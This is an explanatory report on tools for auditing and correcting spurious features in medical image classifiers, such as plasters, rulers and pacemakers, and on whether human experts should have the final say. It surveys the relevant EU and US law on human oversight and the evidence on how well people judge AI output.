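Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking on held-out images, using six artefacts from the three image collections. They report average precision, which is high when a person working down the list sees most of the images with the artefact before the clean ones, and is 1 for a perfect ranking. They also ranked the images by the activation of the single neuron that best detected the artefact. The table gives the best result for each approach across the layers and networks they tested.

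| Artefact | CAV | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Microscope rim (inserted) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Timestamp (inserted) | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Extra brightness (inserted) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The CAV usually performs better, presumably because most artefacts involve several neurons. But these results come from the best layers, chosen after the results were known, and a developer who chooses a poor layer can get far worse results. For pacemakers in the VGG16 network, average precision was 0.87 at the tenth convolutional layer and 0.16 at the fourth.

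The ranking also helped reveal mistakes in the human labels. Pahde and colleagues found rulers in images that scored near the top for rulers but weren't labeled as having one. They also found unlabeled pacemakers this way, and a pen mark so faint that an annotator could easily miss it. Among the images they had not altered, some of the highest-scoring had natural black circles or markings much like the ones they had inserted in others. The software can therefore be used to correct human labels, provided that a person confirms what it finds.

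They show examples of these errors but don't count them, so the share of wrong labels is unknown. The errors also affect the table, because average precision counts an unlabelled ruler as a mistake by the tool. The true figure for rulers may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.93.

### Drawing the artefact's outline

Some correction methods require a mask showing which pixels belong to the artefact, and drawing one by hand for each of thousands of images would be slow. The software can make the masks instead. It multiplies the activations by the concept activation vector (CAV), neuron by neuron, and traces the result back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. This produces a heatmap, which a threshold turns into a mask.

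This worked well for the timestamp. In one layer of the ResNet50, 74% of the relevance fell inside the true outline. The masks for the rim looked much worse. Pahde and colleagues measured overlap as the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover, and for the rim it never exceeded 0.16. The networks responded only to the edge of the circle, whereas the true mask covered the whole dark area.

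Poor overlap mattered less than one might expect. When Pahde and colleagues corrected a VGG16 network using the automatic masks, it classified 73% of the images with a rim correctly, the same as with exact masks. The ResNet50 classified 43% correctly with the automatic masks and 51% with the exact ones. Outlining is probably the easiest part of the cycle to hand over completely to the tool, at least for artefacts that have an outline, unlike a change in brightness.

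### Correcting the model can damage it

Once the reviewers have decided that a feature is harmful, the developers can choose among several ways to remove it. Pahde and colleagues compared four:

- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) trains the network further and penalises it when its answer depends on pixels inside the mask.
- RR-ClArC also trains the network further, but penalises it when its answer changes as the activations move along the CAV.
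- P-ClArC involves no training. Each time the network makes a prediction, the software shifts the activations along the CAV to the level typical of clean images.
- Reactive P-ClArC makes the same shift, but only under set conditions, for example when the CAV indicates that the artefact is present.

The table shows the ResNet50's accuracy on ordinary test images, then its accuracy when every image has the artefact. The uncorrected network received the same kind of extra training without any penalty.

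| Method | Skin images, rim | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest radiographs, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87%, 28% | 97%, 62% | 81%, 44% |
| RRR, exact masks | 84%, 51% | 97%, 82% | Not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 86%, 76% | 97%, 96% | 82%, 79% |
| P-ClArC | 82%, 59% | 83%, 92% | 72%, 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87%, 60% | 97%, 92% | 81%, 76% |

RR-ClArC clearly did best here, and it almost closed the gap for the timestamp and the brightness. P-ClArC reduced the reliance on all three artefacts but made the network worse on ordinary images. VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images fell from 85% to 42%.

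Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage. P-ClArC sets every image to the same level along the CAV for the rim, so it also removes any valid information that the CAV carries, such as dark edges in the lesion itself. The reactive version avoids most of the harm to ordinary images by leaving them unedited, and VGG16 kept an accuracy of 84% on them. But it still edits images with the rim, and VGG16 classified only 59% of those correctly. Editing also doesn't teach the network a better way to recognise melanoma.

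When a CAV comes from a classifier, it is the direction that best separates two groups of images, and other features in the images can tilt it. Such a CAV detects the rim well but may be a poor guide to what should be removed. For removal, Pahde and colleagues favour a second kind, which they calculate from how each neuron's activation varies with the label. If the penalty used in the training methods is too strong, it can suppress valid features as well.

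A reviewer has to check the re-test carefully because its measures can disagree. For the vision transformers, RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity to all three artefacts to zero, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 31% on skin images with a rim and stayed at 42% on images with a timestamp. For the ECG network, P-ClArC cut false alarms on recordings with static from 43% to 2%, even though the network's measured reliance on the static rose slightly. A reviewer who saw only the sensitivity scores would have approved the faulty transformers and might have rejected the working ECG network.

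A correction can also cause damage that average accuracy does not show. If the network could no longer recognise a rare form of melanoma, its accuracy over thousands of test images would barely change. Software can test for that loss only if someone who knows the disease thinks to request the test and collects the images.

### Deciding in advance what counts as valid

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* moves the expert's judgement earlier. In Reveal2Revise, the expert looks at a suspect and says whether it is valid. With SemanticLens, people list valid and spurious concepts before the search, and the software then compares every neuron with the list.

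The software collects the image patches that most activate a neuron and passes them through a second model that places images and text in a common space. The average position of the patches represents the neuron. A phrase such as "ruler" also has a position in this space, so the software can measure how close the phrase is to the neuron. It subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty prompt from each score, then records the neuron's best match among the valid phrases and its best match among the spurious ones. It also measures how much each neuron contributes to the diagnosis.

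The researchers tried this on a VGG16 network that separates melanoma from other lesions, using a second model trained on skin images. They took many of the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check for asymmetry, irregular borders, colour, diameter and evolution. The software found neurons for several of these valid concepts, but also for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The neurons for plasters and reddened skin contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma".

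The researchers labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output as spurious and pruned them, so the network no longer used them. As an alternative, they removed training images with artefacts, pasted artefacts at random onto the remaining images and retrained the network. Accuracy on clean melanoma images rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The paper reports this result for the two remedies together.

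Pruning appeared to work on clean images, but the pruned network's accuracy still fell by more than 20% when the researchers added a reddish tint to images of other lesions. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. Removing the 40 neurons that matched a phrase on the list did not remove the shortcut, probably because other neurons carried some of the same information. In the P-ClArC results, too, editing a trained network worked less well than training it further.

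SemanticLens matches neurons to concepts without human input, as the paper says, but the rest of the audit still needs people. They write the list of concepts and have to inspect important neurons that match nothing on it. For example, when the researchers inspected an ImageNet network's unmatched neurons for "ox" by hand, they found some that responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. They could then add these concepts to the spurious list. Across 26 other ImageNet classes, the software found none for which the network relied on valid concepts alone.

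A list can save a lot of work because one decision about "ruler" covers every ruler neuron in every network that anyone audits later. An error in the list would affect all of those audits too. The method also relies on the second model to distinguish similar concepts, and that model could have learned shortcuts of its own.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers gave the experts a much larger part. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, didn't look for suspicious neurons or draw up a list of concepts. They generated pairs of images that a classifier judged differently and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. (The final version appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).)

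Two of the classifiers came from phone apps, two came from academic research, and one was modeled on the winner of a public competition. For each, the researchers trained image generators that take a photograph of a lesion and produce two altered versions, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Both versions have to be realistic and close to the original. The researchers also modified an earlier technique so that the generator would change only features that affect the classifier's output. If the malignant version has darker pigment and more brown spots on the surrounding skin than the benign one, the classifier presumably uses both features.

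Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects. For each of the five classifiers, they then separately reviewed pairs of images made from 192 photographs, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version that classifier had called malignant. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still type in new ones.

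Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, which is reassuring because dermatologists look for it too. But the classifiers also reacted to the surrounding skin, often in opposite ways. Making an image pinker shifted one research classifier's answer towards benign and one phone app's towards malignant. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs and recording how the answers changed. Here the experts raised the suspicion and the software tested it, the reverse of the usual order in Reveal2Revise.

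The dermatologists' comments also show that whether a classifier should ignore red skin or hair is partly an unsettled medical question. SemanticLens lists both as spurious, but DeGrave and colleagues are less sure. They note that a pink rim around a lesion has been linked to melanoma, though also to harmless growths that resemble it, and that hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is.

Even when experts agree that a feature is suspect, they may have to guess where it came from. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior member of the team, suggests that a training set might happen to contain many melanomas on hairy skin. A developer could check this by counting such images. In the audit's close-up images, though, hair usually pushed predictions towards benign, so the explanation would have to differ between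 classifiers.

This approach has limitations that Reveal2Revise doesn't share. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their audit reveals little about features that rarely appear in the photographs, such as patches. Dermatologists may also overlook patterns that influence a network but have no name in medicine. The generator's changes can also make causes hard to separate. It often darkened the skin around a lesion to make the image look malignant, but the audit could not show whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or lighting.

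Reveal2Revise, however, depends on CAVs, which DeGrave distrusts. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), he explains that he avoided a well-known CAV method partly because it assumes that a single direction represents each concept well. The pacemaker results partly support his worry, since the CAV nearly failed in one layer, but they also show that a developer can test the assumption wherever labelled images exist. If nobody has labelled an artefact, the developer has only the first few examples to rely on.

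### How much time does the software save?

Pahde and colleagues argue that their method greatly reduces manual labelling, but they measured ranking quality, not labelling time. Their results allow a rough estimate for one task, finding images that contain a known artefact. They report both AUC and average precision, and subtracting the AUC from 1 gives the average share of clean images that rank above an image with the artefact.

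In a collection with 10,000 clean radiographs and a few that show pacemakers, a person viewing the images in random order would look at about 5,000 clean ones, on average, before reaching any particular pacemaker. Ranking the images with the CAV from VGG16's tenth convolutional layer, which had an AUC of 0.98, would cut that number by a factor of 25, to about 200. The CAV from the fourth layer, which had an AUC of 0.70, would cut it only to about 3,000.

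These are averages, and the last few pacemakers may be much further down the ranking. The procedure stops when a round of inspection changes no labels, but this shows only that the reviewer found nothing new among the highest-scoring images. Someone still has to check a sample of the rest to be confident that they are clean.

Most of the time saved wouldn't be a specialist's, because almost anyone can learn to spot a ruler or a pacemaker. A hospital would be unlikely to pay a dermatologist or a radiologist to look through thousands of images for them. The specialist is needed to decide whether the feature is a valid sign and whether the network should unlearn it. Pahde and colleagues list both decisions among the tasks that still require human supervision, along with inspecting the images that the software retrieves. The number of these decisions depends on how many suspect features the tool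 reports, so a better ranking doesn't reduce it.

DeGrave and colleagues report that a dermatologist took about 30 minutes to review a set of 20 image pairs. At that rate, the 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, or a little under five hours per classifier, not counting the time spent rejecting defective images. The computation took far longer, because each classifier required two image generators, and each took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card.

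Five hours of a dermatologist's time seems a short time to spend auditing a classifier that thousands of people may use, but the study doesn't show whether the generated images saved any time, because nobody audited the same classifiers without them. An audit without the images might take longer, or it might be quicker and find fewer faults. DeGrave notes that some developers of COVID-19 classifiers published only one to three heatmaps as evidence of what their networks had learned. That kind of review takes a few minutes, so a fair measurement of labour saved would have to compare the faults reviewers find as well as the hours they work.

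## Why should a person have the last word, and what does the law require?

Even when software does most of the searching, people usually keep the final say over what a flag means and what to do about it. Supporters of this arrangement give four main reasons: experts have knowledge that the tool lacks, acceptable risk is a matter of values, someone has to answer for harm, and a check should be independent of the thing it checks. These are good reasons, but they mostly support having people set the rules, judge new kinds of flag and test the tool. They are much weaker reasons for having a person review every flag, and the main laws don't require that. Most rules on human review concern decisions about individual patients, and those that cover the model itself don't specify who should judge a flag.

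### What the expert knows

An auditing tool usually can't tell an artefact, such as a chest tube, from a rare sign of disease. As long as the tool lacks the medical knowledge to do this, a person has to supply it.

A person doesn't have to judge every ruler neuron, though, because software can apply one verdict about rulers to all of them, as with SemanticLens's list of concepts. A person needs to revisit the verdict only when the task changes. For example, a network that estimates a mole's width in millimetres ought to use the ruler. The argument from knowledge therefore supports expert review of each new kind of flag and each new task, but not of each additional ruler neuron.

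There may also be a case for bringing the expert in earlier. In *Strategic Governance of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Algorithm Development*, an expert directed an AI system throughout the work instead of approving its output at the end. The study documents 19 interventions, of which the first author classed eight as clinical judgement and five as safety review. The interventions seem to match the kinds of failure that a fully automated version produced. This is one small project, and nobody has independently checked the categories.

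Experts' knowledge also has limits. Nobody spotted by eye that a pneumonia network could tell two hospital systems apart, and dermatologists haven't settled whether red skin around a mole matters. A reviewer's verdict on such a flag is partly a guess. The developer would learn more from an experiment, such as adding the feature to other images and checking whether the model's answers change.

Some critics think AI will soon have better medical knowledge than doctors. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites complex reasoning tasks on which AI systems alone did better than people with access to the same systems, but adds that these tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists similar results from simulated examinations and difficult diagnoses.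 According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the investor Vinod Khosla, the health-technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel are among those who draw the strongest conclusion from such results, arguing that keeping doctors in the loop may eventually make care worse.

Two of those three have a commercial interest in the answer, and diagnosing a patient in a simulated examination is a different task from judging whether a neuron responds to something medically valid. Still, the argument from knowledge depends on a gap between what people and machines know today. If software learned to judge flags as well as dermatologists do, the case for giving a person the final say would depend on the other reasons.

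### How much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether to correct a model often means choosing who bears the risk. In Nauta and colleagues' experiment, retraining made the network much better at finding melanomas beside a patch but slightly worse at finding those without one.

Suppose that a clinic photographs 1,000 melanomas, 50 of them beside a patch. At the sensitivities that Nauta and colleagues measured, the retrained network would find about 16 more of the melanomas beside a patch and about 45 fewer of the others, so it would miss about 29 more cancers overall. Retraining finds more cancers in total only if more than about 13% of melanomas have a patch beside them. (The figures come from patches pasted in by software, and a better correction method would make the choice less painful.)

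Someone who cares only about overall results would keep the ordinary network in this clinic. Someone else might find it unacceptable to use a classifier that misses four in five cancers in an identifiable group of patients, even if the alternative did somewhat worse for everyone else. More measurement can't settle which of them is right, or how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to find one more melanoma.

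A dermatologist has no special authority over this question. In the account given by *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medico-legal review, patients contribute their values and preferences, and clinicians interpret the result in context. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds that patients should be able to question a recommendation and obtain human review, and that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative.

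Once people have made the value judgement, they can often write it down as a rule. A hospital might decide that sensitivity must not fall below 80% in any identifiable group of patients. Software could then test every model against that rule without further human input. The argument from values therefore supports human control over the rule much more than human review of each flag.

People rarely foresee every conflict when they write a rule. Few hospitals would have thought to write one about patches before seeing the trade-off above. The people who set the policy therefore need to hear about results that their rule doesn't cover or that they would find unacceptable. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes a similar arrangement for insurance claims and calls it "human in command". People set the rules, approve changes to them and handle the exceptions,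 while software applies the rules to clear cases. The article comes from a company in the health-insurance business, which has a stake in the subject, but this division of work makes sense.

People may also value human control for its own sake. In a Sermo survey reported by EMARKETER, 99% of physicians wanted doctors to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. Physicians have a stake in their own authority, but patients' wishes deserve some weight whether or not the oversight improves results. Both surveys were about clinical care, so they are weak evidence about who should judge a neuron in a model audit.

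### Who answers for harm

If a classifier misses a melanoma because of a plaster, the patient needs someone to hold to account, because software can't pay damages or lose a medical licence. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients and clinicians should be able to identify who remains answerable for an AI-assisted decision, ask that person to reconsider it and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm.

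A person can be answerable without having checked every item, just as a drug company answers for tablets that nobody inspected one by one. But the person does seem to need some power to prevent the harm, and many arrangements for human review don't provide it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) give an example from case review in *Clinician in the loop*. An endocrinologist looks at a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping the clinician in the loop in this way shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

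In a model audit, similar incentives would probably push reviewers towards accepting flags. A reviewer who dismisses a flag looks negligent if the network later harms someone through that feature. Accepting a false flag leads to a correction that may damage valid parts of the network, but that damage is harder to trace to the reviewer's decision. Holding reviewers personally liable for each verdict could therefore make their judgments worse.

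Several of the 2026 proposals instead divide responsibility according to what each party controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes developers responsible for defining the intended use, documenting limitations and validating updates. Healthcare organisations would handle procurement, local evaluation, training and monitoring, and clinicians would interpret the output for their own patients. Its reason is that an endoscopist can't inspect the training data, modify an update or independently notice that the patient population has changed. According to the gynaecology review, an accountability gap opens when each party assumes another will catch the error.

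On this view, the company that trained the melanoma classifier should answer for the plaster shortcut, because it had the training images and could retrain the network. A dermatologist who advised on the audit would answer for any careless advice. *Beyond Automation* reaches a similar conclusion about clinical decisions and warns against assigning responsibility by having a person sign off at the end of an algorithmic pathway. The need for someone to answer is a good reason to name the organisation in charge of the audit policy, but a poor reason to have an individual sign off every flag.

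### An independent check

A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a tool and a second check each miss one harmful representation in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a hundred. If they both miss the same ones, the second check catches nothing that the tool missed.

People can be independent in this sense. A dermatologist did not learn medicine from the ISIC archive and has no reason to associate plasters with harmless moles, whereas a second AI model trained on the same photographs might have learned that association.

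But a person who reviews only flags can't reduce misses. In the earlier example of a layer with ten harmful neurons, the tool flagged nine, and even a perfect review of those flags would miss the tenth. To find it, someone has to look where the tool reported nothing, for instance by sampling unflagged neurons, running a different kind of search or testing the model on patients from another hospital. The argument from independence supports spending some of the reviewers' time on that work, even if they review fewer flags.

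Reviewers also have to form their own view before they see the tool's. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may just repeat its conclusion when explaining the decision to a patient. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against a related problem by hiding the classifier's answers from their dermatologists, but a reviewer who sees a neuron already labelled "probable artefact" doesn't have that protection.

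Even a careful reviewer can share a model's blind spot, because doctors often supply the labels that the model learns from. If doctors generally misread a certain kind of mole, the model learns the misreading as the right answer, and a doctor reviewing the model may see nothing wrong.

### Why critics call the human in the loop symbolic

The arguments so far assume that reviewers do what the policy asks of them. The main criticism of human oversight is that they often can't. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, argue that it serves more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection. They give three connected reasons:

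- AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale that no earlier practice reached.
- Some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and a single reviewer who is supposed to be neutral tends not to notice them.
- Clinicians work under constraints that leave them no real chance to question an algorithm's output.

They add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, relying on a person who is always available is unrealistic and might increase the risk.

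All of this concerns case review, and not all of it applies equally to model audits. Lack of time is probably a smaller problem for audits, because an audit happens once for each version of a model and may take an expert only a few hours, whereas a clinician has to check every patient's result. A hospital with too few radiologists to check every scan could still benefit from a proper audit done by someone else.

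The objection to a single reviewer, however, gets stronger, because one dermatologist's verdict also applies to patients unlike any they have treated. A feature may also harm only some people. For example, colour patterns that help a network find lesions on pale skin may mislead it on dark skin.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Clinicians would treat the AI's output as one input to a joint deliberation, communities would own governance bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy these tools would take on liability that now falls on clinicians. The last two would shift authority from the person checking individual outputs towards whoever sets the policy.

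Toro-Tobon and colleagues agree with much of this but place more emphasis on what regulators assume. They describe clinician-in-the-loop oversight as borrowed from engineering, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend it. This oversight works only if clinicians can care for their patients and also reliably catch the mistakes of complex software, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues call a fragile assumption because clinicians are already at the limits of their time and attention.

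Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a similar criticism of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies assign them. He argued that such policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system seem legitimate. He proposed that an agency first be required to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

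Current audits of medical models would struggle to pass such a demanding test. The published audits show that people can find shortcuts with the help of software, but they don't measure how often reviewers judge a flag correctly.

These critics show that having a reviewer in place is no evidence of safety, but none shows that patients would be safer without one. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen start from the same point in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* and ask what would make oversight work. According to the summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, human judgement protects patients only when reviewers have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Organisations have to build in these conditions from procurement to decommissioning, because individual vigilance can't make up for their absence.

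A dermatologist who helps to audit the melanoma classifier would only partly meet these conditions. They know skin but may not know what a map of neurons measures, so they need a developer beside them. They can be given enough time, but they often lack authority, especially if the clinic bought the classifier from another company. Their ability to intervene also depends on whether a correction exists. For example, retraining barely helped Pahde and colleagues' vision transformers, and the only effective intervention for a network like that may be to stop using it.

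### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly and decide not to use it. The article also covers overriding an output and stopping the system.

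Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output. It comes close for only one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, but there is no such rule for medicine.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines the legal duties for software that reads prostate scans. In its case study, uncertain scans go to manual review, and users must be able to override a decision or send a case to a radiologist, for example when the image is poor. The article treats this as a way to meet the oversight requirement, although a radiologist wouldn't review every scan.

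The Act also requires hospitals to appoint qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and to give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities. This comes close to the commentary's conditions of authority and ability to intervene. *Automation bias in the AI Act* is more sceptical about the psychological part, arguing that the Act focuses on developers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A duty to make people aware of a bias would also be hard to enforce.

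These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The second group includes medical devices that an outside body must assess under device law.

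The Omnibus also allows two ways in which the duties might not reach a particular device:

- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit duties in the Act, including human oversight, because another safety law already gives equal or better protection. The prostate case study found no specific oversight requirement in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, so it would be hard to justify limiting Article 14 on this ground.
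- A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption could discourage developers from correcting their models. Suppose a company finds the plaster shortcut in a classifier it has sold since 2025. It can keep selling the classifier under the old rules if it leaves the network alone, but retraining might count as a significant design change, which would require the company to comply with the full Act. The new Article 111 and its explanatory recital don't make clear whether retraining to remove a shortcut is such a change.

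### Duties that reach the model itself

Article 14 applies to model audits only indirectly. It concerns the period when a system is in use, but overseers have to understand the system's limitations, and an audit is a good way to find them.

Other parts of the Act come closer. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and requires practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to affect health and safety. The link between plasters and benign moles in the ISIC images seems a clear example. A recital of the Omnibus also lists unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness among the risks the high-risk rules are meant to address.

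To look for bias, a developer may need sensitive information, such as patients' ethnic origin. A new Article 4a allows its use under strict conditions. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the information and delete it once the bias has gone or the retention period ends. These rules affect methods like ICON decomposition, which depend on annotated features.

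Article 43 makes all these requirements part of the assessment a device goes through before sale. For many medical devices, the assessor is a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. This gives someone other than the developer a say over the model, but the notified body relies mainly on the developer's documents and test results.

These provisions require much of what a model audit does, but none of them requires a dermatologist to judge each suspicious representation or gives a human reviewer the final say over the audit's flags. A developer could search for shortcuts by hand, use an auditing tool or let software make most of the decisions, as long as the evidence satisfied the assessor.

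### When a human decision weakens the patient's position

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a company relies on one of the main exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

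As Ankolekar explains, most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. The clinician's involvement is supposed to protect the patient, but it can also weaken the patient's claim to an explanation. When a dermatologist approves every answer from the melanoma classifier after a glance, the patient gets little benefit from the review and may lose rights they would have had if the software had acted alone.

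The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned a credit-scoring company, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that a doctor who always follows an AI's reading is like such a lender. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to medicine, since a doctor usually has other evidence and a professional duty to weigh it.

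Ankolekar also says the AI Act gives patients grounds to ask for an explanation. The Act's right to an explanation is narrower than this suggests, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. Those include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not most diagnostic devices, which come under Annex I.

Article 22 of the GDPR hardly applies to model audits, because it covers automated decisions about individual people. A verdict on a plaster neuron may affect thousands of people, but it isn't a decision about any particular one of them.

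### American rules

American law sometimes treats human review as a substitute for a regulator's check of the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives doctors recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the melanoma classifier wouldn't qualify. The FDA doesn't examine the model in software that does qualify, and the doctor becomes the main safeguard. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to this shift of responsibility.

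For software that counts as a device, the FDA evaluates evidence of safety and effectiveness for a stated use. The agency recommends clinician review, but no general rule requires it for every output, and the FDA has authorised some devices that work without it. The agency also reviews the model itself, and a 2022 law covers later changes to it. Under that law, a developer can describe in advance how it plans to modify a device and test the result. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan might let a company remove a shortcut faster, but the law doesn't specify who must judge whether the shortcut is harmful.

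According to *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the FDA or national laboratories can do some of the checking centrally and hospitals can test whether a product works in their own setting, but a large part of the governance still falls to the individual clinician, who presumably knows the patient and the local system.

State law can be much more specific about human review. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary. The same applies to direct denials of prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance. According to the Legislature's summary, the director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The law took effect on 1 July 2026.

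An earlier version of the bill would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the final text does not. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law as preventing insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. This is fair, because software may still prepare the recommendation.

The duty covers only denials, so an insurer can let software approve claims by itself. This makes sense because a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. An audit policy could likewise let software order further tests of a network but let only a person dismiss a flag.

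Enforcement may be difficult. Knight describes insurers' reviewers approving recommendations in batches, with a name and a time as the only record. Such a record can prove that a medical director approved a denial, but not that they exercised independent judgement.

The table sets out how far each rule reaches.

| Rule | What it requires of people | Case review | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Yes, but not for every output | Indirectly |
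| AI Act, Articles 10 and 43 | Developers must look for harmful biases, and an assessment covers the result | No | Yes, with no named reviewer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person must step in on request in many fully automated decisions | Yes | No |
| US exemption for decision support | Doctors must be able to review the basis for a recommendation | Yes | No |
| FDA rules for devices | Depends on the device's stated use | Sometimes | Yes, with no named reviewer |
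| Arizona's House Bill 2175 | A medical director must review each denial on grounds of medical necessity | Yes | No |

Liability law may influence model audits more than any oversight rule. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive that treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective product can then claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. A developer facing such claims has a reason to find the plaster shortcut before it harms a patient, whether a dermatologist or a program makes the final judgement.

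## How well do people judge what a tool tells them?

A reviewer makes an audit safer only if they can tell correct flags from false ones. Experiments on case review suggest that this is difficult, since people often accept wrong advice from software and tend to miss what the software missed. There is much less evidence on model audits. In the most relevant experiment, explanations didn't lead people to reject faulty models when nobody had told them what fault to look for.

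### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

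In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) made the same comparisons for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and will update the analysis as new studies appear. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
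| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helped people, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This standard is slightly harsh, because an organisation doesn't always know in advance which will be better, but it is the right one for deciding whether a reviewer improves on the tool.

The average also covers tasks with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, pairs showed a performance loss when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They showed an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although the confidence interval included zero. Judging a flag is a choice between fixed options, so it belongs to the group that showed a loss.

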